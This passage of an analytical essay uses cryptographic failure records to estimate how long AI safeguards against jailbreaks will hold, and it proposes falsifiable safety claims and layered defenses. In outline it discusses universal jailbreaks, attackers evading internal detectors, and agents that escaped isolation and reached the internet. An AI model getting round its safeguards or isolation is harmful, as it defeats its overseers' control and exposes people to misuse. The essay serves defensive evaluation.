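The two fields also disagree about what counts as a break. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, uses a comparison by David Evans of how often attacks succeed:

| Field | Success rate against a good defense | Rate at which experts call it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 (half the time) | 2^0 (every time) |

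Cryptographers worry about an attack that is only twice as good as guessing, even if nobody could ever complete it, because attacks tend to improve. Carlini called machine learning "crypto pre-Shannon", meaning that it was like cryptography before Claude Shannon gave the field a mathematical foundation in the 1940s. The comparison is deliberately crude, and AI defenses have improved since. The 4.4% success rate in Anthropic's automated test of its classifiers is about 2^-4.5, still far from the figure for computer systems.

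Cryptographic failure rates include attacks that nobody can carry out, so they are too high for predicting practical bypasses. Among the 69 post-quantum entries of 2017, counting only the 20 breaks that were demonstrated or almost instantaneous would lower the failure rate from 48% to 29%. But the evidence for AI defenses is often weaker, which calls for a larger discount. Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) describes a defense that a leading security conference accepted although its evaluation code contained a bug. Changing one line of the code cut the model's accuracy to 0%.

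On balance, a claim that nobody will get through an AI safeguard deserves a larger discount than the same claim about a cipher. The AISI tests support this, since its experts got through every system they tested up to late 2025. Cryptographic failure rates are so far an optimistic starting point for estimating how often AI safeguards will fail.

### Restating the claim so that it can fail

"No general bypass for 12 months against a funded team" doesn't define a bypass, a team or a budget. A version that outsiders could score might read:

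*From January 1 to December 31, 2027, no team of five experts with $1 million, full knowledge of the safeguard's design and ordinary paid access will find one automatic method that makes the model answer at least 40 of 50 harmful requests, chosen in advance, about as well as it would without safeguards. The probability that this claim holds is 90%.*

The "automatic method" follows *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which defines a universal jailbreak as a function that rewrites any question so that the model responds as it would with unrestricted access. A person may do the rewriting if it is trivial. The developer could keep the 50 requests secret but publish their hash digest, so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and could let outside experts grade the answers.

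A few more rules would close the remaining loopholes. The developer has to log every change to the safeguard and cap the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. A bypass counts even if the developer fixes it the same day. If the developer withdraws the model in June, the claim is recorded as censored rather than correct, because no one can tell whether the safeguard would have kept holding. If someone steals the weights, the claim has failed, but the theft is counted separately, with other bypasses that avoided the safeguard altogether.

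Readers can judge a developer over several claims if it states a probability for each. One failure wouldn't refute a 90% claim. But if the 90% estimates were accurate, four or more of ten independent claims would fail only about 1.3% of the time.

### From failure rates to a chance of surviving

The next step is to choose a comparison group before looking at the safeguard's own results. Bernstein points out that a list of schemes looks perfect on the day the organizers remove the broken ones, because flaws in the rest take time to find. A developer who has just fixed every known jailbreak also has a perfect record, which is equally poor evidence that the safeguard will hold.

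Cryptographic contests supply two groups. About a third of new designs broke within a year. Of the designs that survived their first year or so, about 25% broke in the next five years. If the hazard rate h is constant, then

h = −ln(share still unbroken) ÷ years

new designs: −ln(2/3) ÷ 1 ≈ 0.41 a year

surviving designs: −ln(0.75) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.06 a year

A safeguard belongs with the surviving designs only if outsiders have seriously attacked the same version for about a year. Few AI safeguards stay unchanged that long, so most developers should start from 0.41.

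The effort factor k is the amount of effort that attackers put in each year, divided by the amount that the comparison group received. The chance of surviving t years is

S = e^(−hkt)

For one year, this gives:

| Comparison group | Same effort (k = 1) | Ten times the effort (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | 67% | 2% |
| Surviving designs | 94% | 56% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured h for AI safeguards and k is a guess. But they show how much a developer has to assume to justify 90%. The safeguard would have to either belong with the surviving designs and attract less than 1.8 times their usual attack effort, or belong with the new designs and attract only about a quarter of the usual effort.

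Effort can also change during the year, as it did when Anthropic set Claude to work on HAWK. If k rises from 1 to 10 after six months, one-year survival is 11% for new designs and 73% for surviving ones. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that prevent their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. That would keep k down for outside attackers only as long as the safeguards hold.

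### Does ten times the effort mean ten times the hazard?

The formula assumes that the hazard rises in proportion to effort, which may be wrong. The hazard may rise more slowly than effort if attackers duplicate each other's work or if some schemes have no weakness to find. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green's hope that AI cryptanalysis will give people "real confidence" in the hard problems that withstand it. But the hazard may rise faster than effort if attackers combine partial discoveries, as two copies of Claude did in the attack on HAWK.

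Here is one-year survival at k = 10 under five different assumptions, each fitted to the same contest records:

| Assumption | New designs | Surviving designs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rises in proportion to effort | 2% | 56% |
| Same, but hazards vary between schemes, as in Brown's rule | 17% | 60% |
| Hazard rises with the square root of effort | 28% | 83% |
| Half of the schemes are unbreakable | 50% | 63% |
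| Hazard rises with effort to the power 1.5 | Under 0.001% | 16% |

At k = 1, all five assumptions give 67% for new designs and 94% for surviving ones, so records of ordinary contests can't show which assumption is right. Finding out requires a case in which effort changed.

The nine signature schemes that NIST kept in May 2026 are a small case of this kind. If we treat them as surviving designs, we would expect about 0.3 of them to have broken by early December with ordinary effort (k = 1), or about 2.6 with ten times the effort (k = 10). The one clear break, HAWK's, is consistent with either figure, since the chance of at least one break is 26% at k = 1 and the chance of no more than one is 22% at k = 10. If the attacks on some versions of SNOVA also came after May, there were two breaks, and ordinary effort would produce two or more only about 3% of the time. Even then, nobody outside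 the AI companies knows how much effort went into attacking these schemes.

The formula also assumes the hazard is the same every day. That looks wrong for Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025, in which nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days but four people did in the last two. At a constant rate, the chance that all four would finish in the last two of seven days is (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. The participants probably needed several days to build an attack, though they may also have shared hints or worked harder near the deadline. A short test in which nobody breaks the safeguard is therefore weaker evidence that it will hold than the formula implies.

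A developer can also start from the safeguard's own test results. Anthropic's newer classifiers withstood 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, the team in the restated claim can afford 10,000 hours. Applied to hours of attack instead of years, Brown's rule, T/(T+t), gives the classifiers a 1,700/11,700 chance, or about 15%, of surviving those 10,000 hours. The rule's survival estimates were too low for the 2017 contest entries, and some attackers get more done in an hour than others, but this estimate is at least based on attacks on an AI safeguard.

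### What cryptographers do instead of trusting one number

Because security estimates are so uncertain, cryptographers try to limit the damage from a wrong one. The simplest way is to add margin, as with 256-bit keys. An AI developer could likewise require a safeguard to withstand ten times the effort stated in the claim, or leave some dangerous material out of the public model's training data so that a jailbreak gives an attacker less.

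Combining two schemes can also reduce the risk of failure. If each has a one-third chance of failing within a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 11%. If there is a 10% chance that a single attack would break both, and each scheme's overall chance of failure is still one-third, the chance that both fail rises to 16%. Brown finds that most of the benefit of combining schemes comes from their independence. Trail of Bits' *Quantum is unimportant to post-quantum* (2024) calls a greater variety of underlying mathematical problems the main benefit of the post-quantum schemes, ahead of resistance to quantum computers.

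The security company ON2IT says in its blog post *The risk of rushing into post-quantum cryptography* that the NSA requires two layers of encryption in one of its programs for classified data. The company adds that if the layers' keys are related, breaking one layer can expose everything.

AI developers also use layers, such as trained refusals, classifiers and account bans, but it's hard to know how independent these are. Suppose that 10% of attacks get past the refusals alone and 10% get past the classifier alone. If the layers were independent, 1% would get past both. If a test finds 5%, the same tricks are defeating both layers, and the classifier stops only half of the attacks that get past the refusals, rather than 90%. Developers could publish the rates for each layer alone and for both together.

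Extra layers of defense may also make a successful attack less useful. In the interview with Carlini, the host describes an experiment in which attackers had to make a model write database queries without setting off a detector inside it. They evaded a single detector with little loss in the quality of the queries. They also evaded detectors placed at every layer of the model, but the resulting queries were bad. Carlini supports layered defenses, though he warns that a fundamentally different attack might get past all of them at once.

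Cryptographers also try to make components replaceable. In its December 2026 advisory, the NSA treated the ability to replace cryptography as at least as important as its strength and told organizations to identify equipment they can't update, Otto reports. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A downloadable AI model may likewise be impossible to secure after its release.

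For a hosted model, the developer can replace a classifier or put firm limits outside the model. Carlini gives the example of a web-browsing agent. Ordinary software can block it from typing into a password box, whatever the model outputs. The limit isn't perfect, since some websites build password boxes in ways the software won't recognize, but a prompt can't change the rule.

Finally, cryptographers set retirement dates in advance, as NIST did for SHA-1. A developer could put an expiry date on a safety claim in the same way. If the claim should expire when the chance of survival falls to 90%, the time limit is −ln(0.9) ÷ hk, or:

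| Comparison group | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | 3 months | 9 days |
| Surviving designs | 22 months | 2 months |

The table suggests that a developer should retest a safeguard whenever a much stronger attacking model appears, and not wait for the scheduled date.

### How one safety case treats time and effort

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, wrote an example for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They argue that the developer will notice when the safeguards weaken and respond before the expected harm passes a set limit. They don't predict how long the safeguards will last.

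The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Paid testers, who should on average be more skilled than the novice, try to get answers to a list of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers they get per hour spent evading the safeguards. Testers keep their accounts when a real user would lose theirs, but the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

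A model then converts these hours into risk. Suppose an attacker makes r requests at a rate of Q per day. Without safeguards this takes r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for all r requests takes E(r) days, the attacker needs this many days to reach the same chance of success:

r/Q + E(r)

An invented example shows why universal jailbreaks matter. Making 300 requests at three a day takes 100 days. Finding a universal jailbreak in 40 hours adds only five working days. If each request instead needs its own jailbreak, and each takes four hours to find, that adds 150 days, for a total of 250. Experts have to estimate how many attackers would give up before then. The developer then calculates the yearly risk by multiplying the average chance of success by the number of attempts a year and the damage each success would do.

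The developer keeps testing after launch and retrains the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. If the developer predicts from these tests that the risk will pass the limit, it has one month to fix the problem or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. Because attackers need time to complete their projects, the risk took three months to pass the limit. A one-month response was therefore fast enough in the simulation.

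Using a duration this way is better than promising that a safeguard will hold for a year, because the argument can remain valid after a successful jailbreak. But Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three months depend on the settings they chose for the simulation, so neither duration is a measurement.

The argument also requires the developer to learn of the jailbreak quickly, since the month starts only when it identifies the risk. OpenAI took 55 days to understand that its agents were reaching the internet. After a similar delay, a one-month response would finish at about 85 days, barely within the three months. A seven-month delay, like the one in Anthropic's fourth incident, would be far too long. The comparison is rough because those incidents were failures of isolation, not jailbreaks. Testers who search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as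 Clymer and colleagues recommend, might shorten the delay, but they could still miss a jailbreak that a criminal keeps private.

The safety case wouldn't support the claim about a funded team, because a budget of $1 million is more than 30 times the novice's limit, or five bits. Clymer and colleagues also say that the method works poorly when an attacker can do serious harm with a few requests or within a few days. Hacking may be such a case, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median takeover of AISI's hardest simulated network took about 15 hours.

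### The cost of discounting too much

Discounting a claim too heavily can also do harm. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that when the US government issued its warnings about encryption in December 2026, experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption and urged calm. They still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found real weaknesses but no immediate threat to the public. Otto reports that Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organizations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

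Someone who distrusts an old scheme too much may rush to a worse one. If an organization had replaced elliptic curves with SIKE in 2021, researchers would have broken its new scheme the following year. Using both together would have kept the protection of elliptic curves.

In AI, Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious tests will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. If a developer keeps restricting models over threats that never materialize, its staff may stop taking the tests seriously. Restrictions also affect people with good reasons to use the model, such as defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

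How precise the discount needs to be depends on the decision. A precaution that would fully prevent a loss is worth buying if it costs less than the loss multiplied by the chance of failure. For a safeguard comparable to the surviving designs and attacked with ten times the usual effort, the chance of failure within a year is 44% if the hazard rises in proportion to effort and 17% if it rises with the square root of effort. A precaution that costs 10% of the loss is worthwhile at either figure. One that costs 30% is worthwhile only at 44%, so for that decision the developer needs to know how the hazard depends on effort.
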